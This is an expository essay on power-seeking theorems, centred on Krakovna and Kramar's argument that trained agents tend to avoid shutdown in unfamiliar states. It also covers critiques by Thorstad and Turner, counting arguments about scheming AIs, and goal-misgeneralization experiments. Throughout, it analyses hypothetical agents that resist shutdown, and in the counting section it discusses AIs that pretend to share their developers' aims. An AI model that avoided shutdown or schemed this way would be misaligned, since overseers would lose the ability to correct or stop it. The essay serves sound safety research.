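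In another test, the researchers trained a network only on goals in three of the four rooms, and it could also reach goals in the fourth. If the objective for each goal input were drawn separately, that success would be a remarkable coincidence. The test was fairly easy, though. The researchers trained the network on correct values, which an agent learning from reward doesn't have. The design also relied on describing goals and states in the same way, so that what the network learned about a place as a state would help when that place became a goal.

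We can give a goal mapping the same kind of structure. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, do this for medical treatment, where the context is a patient's fixed characteristics, such as age and weight, and the rewards depend on it through a matrix. In the simplest version of this idea, the pursued objective is

$$m(g) = W e(g),$$

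where $e(g)$ is a list of $k$ numbers that encodes the input and $W$ is a matrix with one row for each state and $k$ columns. Belogolovsky and colleagues assume that the numbers in a context are non-negative and add up to 1. The objective for any input is then a weighted average of $k$ basic objectives, and if none of those has a negative reward, no input can produce one.

Suppose the code for "red" is (1, 0), the code for "blue" is (0, 1) and the code for "green" is (½, ½). The robot's rewards for "green" are then the average of its rewards for the two trained words. When given "green" in a training room, it will value the red and blue pads equally and assign no reward to a green one. The shared structure rules out many of the objectives that "green" could have had before, but it doesn't produce the intended one. To produce it, the code would have to contain some information about the colour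 green, and the robot would have to have learned how to use that information.

In the wing, the matrix might produce these rewards:

| State | "red" | "blue" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Nearest alcove | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Middle alcove | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Far alcove | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Best choice at the entrance ($\gamma = 0.9$) | dock | nearest alcove | dock |

Suppose we swap the dock's row of $W$ with the nearest alcove's row. This exchanges the two places' rewards for every word. The nearest alcove now gives a reward of 5 at each step after "red", 1 after "blue" and 3 after "green", and the robot goes there after all three words.

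The argument works for any matrix. Suppose shutdown is the best choice after some input $g$. Swapping the dock's row with an alcove's row has the same effect on the rewards for $g$ as the swap in Krakovna and Kramar's proof, so the robot no longer shuts down after $g$. The swap moves rewards from one state to another without creating new ones, so they all stay non-negative. Different alcoves give different matrices, as before. The swapped matrix also still fits the training, provided that:

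- the robot never visited the dock or the alcove in training, with any input;
- it had no route to either of them from any state it did visit.

Turner and Tadepalli define orbits for any set of parameters whose entries one can permute, so their counting result applies to matrices as well as vectors. For each input, the compatible matrices in every orbit that make the robot avoid the dock outnumber those that make it shut down by at least three to one. If the draw gives a matrix and its swapped versions the same probability, the bound of 3/4 holds for every input, including "green".

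The proof does not need the linear form. It would also work for a network that computed rewards from states and inputs in a complicated way, as long as swapping all the rewards of two untouched states gave another mapping that the network was equally likely to learn.

The conditions are stricter than they were for separate draws, because training with one word now affects the others. If the robot had trained in the wing after "blue", that training would have partly fixed the rows that determine its rewards there after "green". The bound also no longer holds in familiar rooms, because the robot has visited them with trained words.

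Shared structure also affects the correlation between the robot's choices after different words. Suppose again that, for each word, only one of the four places in the wing gives any reward, and that each place is equally likely to be the one. Each of four words then has a one-in-four chance of sending the robot to the dock, but the chance that at least one of them does depends on the shared structure.

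| How the four words are related | Chance of avoiding the dock after a given word | Chance that at least one of the four words leads to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each word | 3/4 | 0.68 |
| Every word favours a different place | 3/4 | 1 |
| Every word favours the same place | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If each word makes the robot favour a different place, there is always exactly one that leads to the dock, and the operator only has to find out which. If all the words make it favour the same place, then three times out of four no word leads to the dock. The theorem gives the same figure for both robots, although they are very different for someone who wants to be able to shut them down.

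A matrix of this kind does not help with the instruction "dock", either. The robot may have learned to assign high reward to the docks in its training rooms when given that instruction, but the new dock has its own row, which training has not affected. That row can still be swapped with an alcove's row, so the bound of 3/4 holds even after "dock". The agent needs structure across states to connect the new dock with the old ones.

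### When states share structure

In the full model of Belogolovsky and colleagues, each state has a list of features, and the reward is

$$R_g(s) = e(g)^{\top} B\, \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $B$ is a matrix that the agent has to learn. Two states with the same features get the same reward, whatever the input. If every state had a feature of its own, this would be the model with a row for each state.

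In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that depend only on one set of features, the items the player holds at the end, with a fixed value for each key, sword and so on. They swap the values of two kinds of item instead of two states. An agent that stays in the first room because it values keys will leave to fetch a sword if the values of keys and swords are swapped, provided it can explore well enough to find the sword. The number of swaps then depends on how many kinds of item there are, not on how many different screens the game could show.

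Suppose the robot's rewards in the wing depend on only two features, being a dock and being an alcove, and neither occurred in training. All three alcoves then have the same reward, so only one swap is possible and the guaranteed share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot shuts down if the alcove reward is less than a tenth of the dock reward. The probability of this is 1/20, compared with 1/2916 when each alcove has its own reward, but the robot still avoids the dock 95% of the time.

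If docks did occur in training, training constrains the feature's value. A robot that learned to drive to the docks in its training rooms after "dock" gives the new dock the same high reward, because it has the same feature. If the robot represents the alcoves as ordinary floor, on which it learned not to linger after "dock", it shuts down as instructed. If it represents them as something new, training has not fixed their value. Suppose the dock's reward is 1 and the alcoves' reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The nearest alcove is then worth more than the dock whenever its reward is above 0.1, so the robot disobeys 90% of the time. Familiarity with docks is therefore not enough unless the alternatives also resemble things that the robot learned to pass over.

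Thorstad raises a related objection to counting arguments in general. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and valuing the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping these values would produce a person who likes robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of swaps that lead to crime without making him much more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, it need not be luck that an agent values shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown.

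Thorstad mainly criticizes the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which leaves out learning. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this criticism, because they swap only rewards that training has not determined. Thorstad's upbringing taught him about robbery, so they would not swap the values he places on helping and robbing. But people who have learned not to rob also tend to disapprove of kinds of theft that nobody ever mentioned to them. If an agent generalizes in a similar way, outcomes it never met in training can still be far from interchangeable.

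For the robot, the objection has force if it learns features like "dock" and "floor", and much less if the wing is unlike anything it has seen. Counting can't settle which is true. The assumption that matters in the derivation is that the draw treats the untouched outcomes alike. As long as it does, the prediction holds for each input, even when one input's objective depends on another's. If the draw favours some outcomes, the prediction can fail with one input or with many. It can also become stronger, since a learner might just as well be biased against docks.

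### Five mappings that fit the same training

To see some mappings that satisfy the constraints from the robot's training, suppose that each training room had only one pad, either a red one on the left or a blue one on the right, and that the engineers used the word for that pad.

| Mapping | "green" in a room with red, blue and green pads | "red" at the entrance of the wing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: each word stands for pads of that colour | drives to the green pad | has nothing to pursue, since there are no pads |
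| Input-blind: the same objective for every word, such as reaching any pad | drives to the nearest pad | has nothing to pursue |
| Proxy: "red" stands for the left side, "blue" for the right | depends on how the agent treats a new word | takes the leftmost exit, even if it leads to the dock |
| Intended plus a shared component: each word stands for its colour, and all words also give some reward for warm places | drives to the green pad, unless warmth outweighs it | goes to a warm alcove, if there is one |
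| Arbitrary table: correct for "red" and "blue" in the training rooms, anything elsewhere | could do anything | avoids the dock with probability at least 3/4, under an even draw |

Only the arbitrary table behaves as the theorem predicts without further assumptions. The proxy mapping's prediction is definite, but it depends on the layout of the wing, not the number of alcoves. Under the intended mapping, the robot is indifferent between the dock and the alcoves, since none of them gives a reward. If the robot lost a point at every step, as in some reward schemes, it would go straight to the dock.

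The shared component is the most interesting of the five for shutdown, because it can be very small. In the training rooms, it has to be too weak to draw the robot away from the pads. Suppose a pad gives 1 per step and is three steps away, and a warm spot that gives $c$ per step is one step away in the opposite direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the pad is worth 8.1 and the warm spot $10c$, so the behaviour in training is optimal as long as $c$ is at most 0.81. The wing has no pads, so even if $c$ is 0.001, a warm alcove is worth more than a dock that gives nothing, and the robot goes to the alcove. Multiplying all the rewards in the wing by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the component can be arbitrarily weak and still determine what the robot does. It has the same effect after every word, so changing the instruction makes no difference.

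### What more varied training rules out

Training on more goals in more varied rooms rules out some of the five mappings entirely and others only in part.

Input-blind mappings are the easiest to exclude. Such a mapping fits the training only if a single objective belongs to both $C(\text{red})$ and $C(\text{blue})$. Suppose a room contains both pads, and the robot starts some runs one step from the red pad and three steps from the blue one, and others the other way round. If it always drives to the pad that the engineers name, then after "blue" it sometimes passes up a nearby red pad, which requires the blue pad's reward to be at least $10/8.1$, or about 1.23, times the red pad's. By the same reasoning, its behavior after "red" requires the red pad's reward to be at least 1.23 times the blue pad's. A single objective can meet both requirements only if it gives nothing for either pad. So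 only a robot that is indifferent to both pads could be ignoring the word, and it would have no reason to go where the engineers send it. Input-blindness does occur in practice, as later experiments show that some instructed robots ignore their instructions.

To exclude the proxy mapping, the engineers have to put the red pad on the right in some rooms. One such room is enough in principle, because a compatible mapping by definition requires optimal behaviour in every visited state, but a learning algorithm may tolerate small losses in practice. If the red pad is on the right in one room out of a hundred, a robot that always goes left after "red" still succeeds in the other 99.

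*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to maximizing average reward over its training environments, as standard training aims to do, and still pursue a proxy goal. The alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret in any environment, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward. Rare environments then matter as much as common ones, and the paper proves that the kind of misgeneralization it defines can't occur, even if the agent only comes close to the optimum. In randomly generated grid worlds, standard training with random variation produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. So training needs to give enough weight to the cases that distinguish the intended goal from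 the proxy, not just include them.

Varied training limits the shared component but doesn't rule it out. If the engineers send the robot to pads 20 steps away, with a warm spot one step away in the opposite direction, the pad is worth only 1.35 and $c$ can be at most 0.135. Longer trips would lower the limit, but no finite trip lowers it to zero, and any positive $c$ is enough in the wing. Training doesn't limit a component that concerns only things the robot never encountered there, such as alcoves.

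How well varied training deals with the arbitrary table depends on whether the inputs share structure. If each word's objective is drawn separately, training on a new word fixes the robot's behaviour after that word only. An agent that accepts English sentences will always have far more untrained inputs than trained ones. If the objective is instead a matrix times a code of $k$ numbers, training on $k$ suitably different words can determine the rewards for every other word in the training rooms, provided that the robot's behaviour there reveals its rewards precisely enough. Schaul and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in one of their grid worlds. It also did usefully well on the other half, though they had again trained it on correct values.

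With more goals, the robot also visits more places, which leaves fewer swaps. In the matrix version, suppose the engineers carry the robot to the nearest alcove and train it there. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the robot can't get from the entrance to any state it has visited. But the swap argument still works for the other two alcoves, since the robot can't leave the nearest one to reach them. The guaranteed share avoiding shutdown falls from 3/4 to 2/3. It falls to 1/2 after training in the middle alcove as well, and training in all three leaves no guarantee.

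The robot's actual tendency to avoid the dock may nevertheless increase. Take the uniform rewards used earlier, and suppose the training has settled how much the nearest alcove gives. If that is more than 0.1 per step, the alcove is worth more than any possible dock reward, and the robot never shuts down. If the alcove gives nothing, the probability of shutdown is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{x}{9}\cdot\frac{x}{8.1}\,dx \approx \frac{1}{219},$$

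compared with 1/2916 before the training. So a lower $n$ means only that counting tells us less about this robot. What it will do at the entrance then depends on the rewards it has learned.

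## Whether training picks evenly among the compatible mappings

The 3/4 figure for the robot depends on the assumption that training treats every outcome it leaves open the same way. Krakovna and Kramar make a stronger assumption, that training draws evenly from the whole training-compatible set, and they call for research on how likely that is to hold.

### What an even draw could mean

Capping and rounding the rewards, as Thorstad suggests, makes an even draw possible, but the result depends on how the rewards are capped and rounded. Suppose that in the wing only the dock and the three alcoves can give a reward, and that $\gamma = 0.9$.

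| How each of the four rewards is drawn | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 in 16 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, equally likely | about 1 in 1,000 |
| any number between 0 and 1, uniformly | 1 in 2,916 |
| between a millionth and 1, with each power of ten equally likely | 1 in 8 |

Someone could call any of these draws even. The last one suits a person who doesn't know the scale of the rewards and so thinks a reward between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. It makes shutdown more than 300 times as likely as the draw in the row above does. All four results are within the theorem's limit of one quarter, because each draw treats the four places alike.

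The limit does not hold when the reward cap differs between places. If the dock's reward is uniform between 0 and 10 and each alcove's is uniform between 0 and 1, the robot shuts down with probability 0.32. Swapping a dock reward of 5 with an alcove's reward would put the alcove above its cap, so the swapped goal is not in the set. The choice of caps is therefore an assumption about what the agent is likely to value.

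### The albino snake

Thorstad calls the assumption that training picks evenly among the compatible mappings "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and argues that it is implausible for capable agents. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. The person could steal it, but most people would walk away. They could also kill the snake or scare children with it, but these options hardly change the chance that they walk away, because they have learned about theft and cruelty even though they have never seen an unguarded albino snake.

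Thorstad argues that under an even draw, an agent in this position would walk away with a probability of at most one half, and each further option would lower that probability. He thinks this conflicts with what researchers know about leading AI systems. These systems learn to represent features such as "snake" and "theft" and respond to them in new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

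He applies the same reasoning to shutdown. An agent in a new state may have visited similar ones and learned there to honour shutdown requests. He expects an urgent request with good reasons to be more likely to succeed than an unexplained interruption in the middle of a task. He accepts that agents generalize imperfectly and that training should include plenty of experience with shutdown requests. But he denies that the theorem gives any reason to think current training includes too little of it.

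The objection is strong against the claim that training picks exactly evenly among the compatible mappings, but it doesn't show that agents will generalize well. The video-game agent that ran past the moved coin also generalized from its training, and did so wrongly. If agents generalize from features, some compatible goals are much more likely than others, but we still have to find out which.

### What survives of the row swap

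Thorstad does not dispute the swaps. For every goal mapping that sends the robot to the dock, three others still fit its training equally well and send it to an alcove. The swaps also work when one matrix produces the objectives for all the words, since the argument for them doesn't require the words to be independent. His objection threatens the step from the number of mappings to their probability, and how serious the threat is depends on the instruction.

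After "dock", the figure of 3/4 is not credible for a robot that has obeyed the same word in many rooms. The swapped mapping makes it value docks in all those rooms but an alcove in the wing. People who won't steal snakes don't make that kind of exception for albino ones. The objection is weaker after "red", because the robot has learned nothing about docks or alcoves that would favour either. After "green" in a familiar room with ten pads and a dock, the figure of 10/11 is no longer justified, but the prediction probably holds. The robot earned its rewards at pads, so if it generalizes from its training, it would probably drive to one.

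### Whether a trained network has a reward function

A more basic objection is that trained agents may not have learned any reward function to maximize. Alexander Turner, whose earlier theorems supplied the counting method, raised it in a 2023 online discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result. He argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to adjust a network's parameters, and that the network need not form its own reward function that agrees with past rewards, let alone maximize one. He cited a maze-solving agent whose behaviour in new mazes was far closer to what it had been rewarded for than it would have been if the agent were maximizing a random reward function compatible with its training.

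Another participant replied that an agent can behave optimally for some reward function without containing one, just as momentum is conserved in a collision even if the objects are labeled with the wrong numbers. On this view, the agent only needs to act as if it were maximizing some reward function that fits its training.

Turner accepted that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, but objected that assuming a random one predicts new behaviour badly. He preferred the informal hypothesis that agents develop motivations related to the obvious correlates of past reward, because it had led him to expect the maze agent's behaviour.

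Krakovna replied that she had meant "representation" loosely. She agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't generally predict how a network will behave in a new situation, but said it could still predict a tendency to seek power, which many goals share. She also thought that the motivations Turner described were a kind of training-compatible goal and would probably lead to some power-seeking. Turner conceded that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but still thought them improbable. He expected some advanced agents to seek power for other reasons.

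The reply about acting as if optimal addresses the worry about what is inside the network, but not the one about probability. Krakovna's reply is more relevant, since a prediction that holds for many goals doesn't require knowing which goal the agent has. But the prediction does require those goals to be more probable in total than the ones that favour shutdown, and the maze agent is evidence that counting goals isn't a reliable way to determine this.

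### Useful and pursued

Even if avoiding shutdown would help with most goals, agents with those goals may not avoid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things are useful for a wide range of goals and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

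In Krakovna and Kramar's model there is no gap between the two, because the reward vector covers everything the agent cares about and the agent acts optimally for it. An alcove that helps with one of the robot's aims but conflicts with a stronger one has a low total value. Thorstad's distinction then becomes a question about which vectors are likely. A goal mapping can represent the relevant kind of scruple by giving the dock a high reward after "dock" and a low one after "red". The swap argument doesn't establish how probable such mappings are.

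Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A robot that settles in an alcove falls far short of that. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, whereas we want to know what happens given the choices designers will make. He cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that so few assumptions imply only a few pursuits, such as preserving one's options and current aims. Avoiding shutdown is close to preserving one's options, so it may be among the few behaviours these theorems can support.

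### The dispute over counting arguments

Krakovna and Kramar's result is one of a family of counting arguments. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes their general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a counting argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. His argument is that schemers could have a wider range of ultimate goals than AIs that don't scheme, so there are more possible schemers.

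Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. When a network trained to tell cats from dogs sees 100 new photographs, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label them. All are consistent with perfect performance in training, but only one is entirely correct. If training picked evenly among them, the network would label about 50 photographs correctly. Trained networks do far better, so something in training must favour the labellings that generalize.

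The comparison fits Krakovna and Kramar's theorem closely. The new photographs correspond to unvisited states, and swapping the labels of two of them doesn't affect the network's performance in training, just as a swap doesn't affect the robot's training behaviour. The network generalizes to new cats and dogs because they resemble the old ones. But counting might still work for inputs unlike the training photographs. If we showed the network a teapot, its training would give us little idea which label to expect. The wing might resemble what the robot encountered in training, or it might be as unfamiliar as the teapot.

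Belrose and Pope also criticize the principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule can give contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, as the four draws for the robot's rewards did.

Some critics replied that overfitting (fitting the training data without generalizing) is rare today because engineers spent years finding ways to prevent it. Its rarity would then be little evidence about scheming, for which nobody has found such methods. This is a fair point about scheming, but by making it the critics concede that the outcome depends on the training method and not on the number of possibilities. Another critic accepted that an argument from a uniform distribution over goals is very weak, and thought a looser version was somewhat stronger but still weak evidence.

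In an older forum discussion, *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, two participants disagreed about whether counting possible outcomes should affect our expectations when we know the outcomes aren't equally likely. One thought that learning that most of them are bad should make us expect a bad outcome by default. The other objected that nobody had justified talk of a "vast majority" of bad goals, and that experience with earlier technology suggests that people mostly build things that do what they want. For the robot, the question is then how strongly training favors some mappings over others, and which ones it favors.

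### Sampling networks at random

Some researchers have directly compared training with random sampling. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the errors on a batch of training examples. Random sampling instead draws parameters at random and keeps only the settings that fit the training data.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) estimated how often a variant of SGD and an approximation of random sampling arrived at each function that fit the data, using a target function with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The frequencies were similar, though the paper also discusses cases where the two might diverge. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) made the comparison for a range of network designs and datasets. It found that the probability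 of SGD reaching a function depended mainly on the probability of reaching it by random sampling. Settings such as the batch size and learning rate made smaller differences.

These results count against an even draw over goals, because the random draw is over parameters and many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network for the robot has ten on-off parameters. If the first is on, the robot gives every place in the wing the same reward, whatever the other nine are. If it is off, each of the 512 settings of the other nine produces a different set of unequal rewards. An even draw over the 1,024 settings then produces equal rewards with probability 1/2, while an even draw over the 513 resulting goals does so with probability 1/513.

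Mingard concludes that neural networks have a strong bias of this sort and that it is the main reason they generalize. The title of the 2018 paper describes it as a bias towards simple functions. A rule such as "value docks everywhere after 'dock'" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for the wing, so a random draw of parameters would probably favour it.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) disputes that SGD approximates random sampling. In the model it analyses, SGD eventually settles on parameters along a single line, while random sampling gives some probability to every region of the parameter space. By a standard measure, the distance between the two distributions is infinite.

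The findings are compatible, because Mingard compared functions and the 2023 paper compared parameters. If a network's output depends only on the product of two parameters, the settings (1, 4) and (2, 2) behave identically. A learning algorithm that always ends with equal parameters would never produce (1, 4), but it might still produce every product as often as random sampling does. Only the functions matter for predicting what an agent will do. None of this is direct evidence about an agent that learns by acting and might then avoid shutdown, because Mingard measured how networks fit a fixed set of training examples.

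For the robot, the theorem requires only that a mapping and its swapped versions are equally probable. Random sampling meets this condition if the network has a separate, identically distributed parameter for each place in the wing, because training hasn't changed any of those parameters. The condition can fail if the network computes rewards from camera images, because the new dock's reward then depends on parameters that training has already adjusted.

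### A weaker condition

The swap argument can tolerate some unevenness. The following bound is original and has not been peer reviewed.

Suppose there are finitely many compatible mappings, and let $p$ be the probability that the robot shuts down after a given word. For each mapping that leads to shutdown, $n$ swaps produce $n$ compatible mappings that lead elsewhere. No two swaps produce the same mapping, so nothing is counted twice. Now suppose each swapped mapping is at least $c$ times as likely as the original. The swapped mappings then have a total probability of at least $cnp$. They all avoid shutdown, so their total can't exceed $1 - p$, and

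$$cnp \leq 1 - p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \leq \frac{1}{1 + cn}.$$

For the robot, $n = 3$.

| Swapped mapping compared with the original | $c$ | Highest possible chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| equally likely | 1 | 0.25 |
| a third as likely | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| a tenth as likely | 0.1 | 0.77 |

For each swap, the swapped mappings only need to be at least $c$ times as likely as the originals in total, so individual mappings can fall short of that ratio. If the ratio differs between alcoves, the sum of the separate ratios replaces $cn$. The bound is exact in some cases. For example, if only one of the four places gives a reward, and the dock is ten times as likely to be that place as any one alcove, the robot shuts down in 10 cases out of 13, or 77%.

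In other cases the robot is far less likely to shut down than the bound allows. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, the probability of shutdown is 1 in 2,916. If we make every goal that leads to shutdown ten times as likely relative to the others, $c$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.77, but the probability rises only to 0.0034. An even chance of shutdown would require $c$ to be about 1/2,900. These low probabilities depend on the convention that the dock gives its reward only once. If it gives the reward at every step, the probability starts at 0.32, and the same tenfold change raises it to 0.82.

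Describing each alcove as four squares raises $n$ from 3 to 12, and using $cn$ also reduces this problem. If the robot tends to value neighbouring squares alike, a mapping that gives a high reward to just one of them is unlikely, so $c$ falls. If $c$ falls to a quarter, the bound stays at 0.25. Thorstad's Dreamland, with its many similar harmless states, would have a large $n$ and a small $c$ for the same reason.

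### What would make shutdown likely

The ratio $c$ can differ from word to word, and an operator would want it to be small after "dock". Suppose the engineers train the robot with "dock" in several rooms, each with a dock and near, middle and far alcoves like those in the wing. As in the sampling studies, we draw parameter settings at random and keep those that fit the training. For simplicity, suppose also that after "dock" exactly one of the four places in each room gives a reward, which is enough to draw the robot there.

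Suppose also that only one setting in a million applies a single rule, such as "the dock" or "the far alcove", in every room, with the four rules equally likely. The rest assign one of the four places to each room separately. A single-rule setting fits any number of training rooms with probability 1/4, while a room-by-room setting fits $k$ rooms with probability $(1/4)^k$, which soon becomes tiny.

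| Training rooms | Chance that the robot obeys "dock" in the wing | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 0.0009 |

So a learner that starts out almost certain to treat each room separately will, after fifteen rooms, almost certainly obey in a sixteenth. This puts numbers on Thorstad's point about the snake. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but changing it has little effect on the outcome, because each extra room multiplies the odds by four. If the setting were a thousand times rarer, the learner would need about five more rooms to reach the same odds.

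The result depends on whether training separates the intended rule from its rivals. Suppose the dock was on the left in every training room, and settings with the rule "the leftmost place" are as common as settings with the rule "the dock". Both rules fit, so after fifteen rooms they are equally likely. If an alcove is leftmost in the wing, the robot follows "the dock" only about half the time. For that alcove $c$ is about 1, and for the other two it is about 0.0009, so the bound also gives one half. To separate the rules, the engineers would have to move the dock during training, because more rooms of the same kind would still fit both.

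Training can also push $c$ above 1. If the engineers reward the robot for leaving docks alone until it has finished its task, it may learn to leave them alone in general. With $c = 10$ after "red", the robot shuts down with probability at most 1/31, or about 3%. The engineers might want that while the robot is working, but it becomes a problem if the robot responds to "dock" the same way.

Designers could instead try to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The agents collected coins and could lengthen a run by pressing a button. They learned to vary the length at random while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that such agents give up reward whenever a longer run would be better,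 and that this loss can be arbitrarily large.

The swap argument doesn't apply to an agent of this kind, because a reward vector ranks any two runs, including runs of different lengths, and this agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. Making an alcove more rewarding would change what the agent does during a long run, but would give it no reason to choose a long run over a short one. As with the robot and the word "dock", this indifference might not carry over to places unlike the training worlds.

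## Experiments on which goal an agent learns when it is trained on one goal at a time

To find out which compatible goal an agent learns, researchers train small agents in settings where several goals require the same behaviour, then test them in settings where those goals require different behaviour. The agents in the following experiments receive no goal input, so each pursues a single objective instead of having a goal mapping.

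### The moved coin

In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same as one that wanted to reach the end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar use this game to illustrate their training-compatible goal set. The coin is at the end of the level in the visited states and somewhere else in the unvisited ones. They list two types of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end.

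Their definition admits many more goals, such as one that rewards standing under a particular ledge whenever the coin has moved. The agent learned one of the two goals that a person would think of, although nobody would think of almost all the goals in the set. Listing only those two makes sense if training favours goals defined by features such as coins and level ends, but the proof counts goals state by state.

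### The cheese maze

The maze-solving agent that Turner cited against the even draw was a simulated mouse that had to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner, and the mouse received a reward only for reaching the cheese. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

Reward vectors that fit this training can assign any rewards to the squares of a new maze. Turner gave the example of a vector that rewards only the bottom-left square. Most compatible vectors would not reliably send the mouse to the cheese or to the top-right corner, so he concluded that picking evenly among them would almost never produce the observed behaviour.

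We can illustrate the strength of this argument with invented numbers. Suppose each new maze has 200 open squares, 20 of them in the corner block, and the mouse is patient enough that distance doesn't matter. Under an even draw, each square is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the mouse heads for the block one time in ten. Different mazes consist of different states, so their rewards are independent, and the chance that the mouse heads for the block in all ten of ten mazes is one in ten billion. If instead the mouse has learned to like the corner and goes there 80% of the time, the chance is about 11%. Ten such runs would therefore favour the learned preference over the even draw by about a billion to one.

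By contrast, before Turner saw the mouse in new mazes, his preferred informal hypothesis led him to predict that the mouse would tend to go to the corner block and search for cheese more strongly once there.

Turner and his collaborators also suggested a reward function that might fit the mouse's behaviour after the fact. In this account, the mouse values being near the top-right corner, gets a bonus for sharing a square with the cheese, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. They doubted that a detailed check would support this account, partly because they suspected that the mouse's priorities changed with its position in the maze.

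### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

The cheese maze is only one training set-up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the training and measured the result of each version.

Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. An agent saw the maze as an image and had to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the run, and lost 0.1 for every other step. A run ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached anything. The object stayed the same throughout a training stage of three million steps, but the maze was new in every run.

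The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which was red or black and had any of the four shapes. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108. For a later part of the study, they added agents trained with a distractor (an extra object that had no effect on the reward), which brought the total to 298.

They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if any. The test used 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that had never served as goals. Each agent had 100 runs with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training on a single goal object at a time does not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects.

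The researchers first checked whether the choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score using the Elo system for rating chess players, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one player beats the other. If an agent usually prefers A to B and B to C, the scores imply it will prefer A to C even more strongly. No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences.

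Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the results for the remaining quarter. Among the held-out pairs that were not nearly tied, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The preferences also depended on the training in regular ways:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. There were exceptions, however, and an agent trained on a red diamond cared more about red than about diamonds.
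- Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
- A feature that appeared in both stages became more valuable and held back the other feature of the second goal. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

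When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could therefore change what the agent ended up valuing. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. Agents trained on black objects mostly learned to look for the shape.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, without observing the agent. The model describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has. The agent's value for the object is

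$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ is a list of ten numbers that changes during training and $S$ is a matrix that is the same for all agents. The matrix controls how quickly an agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{v(a)}}{e^{v(a)} + e^{v(b)} + 1},$$

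where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

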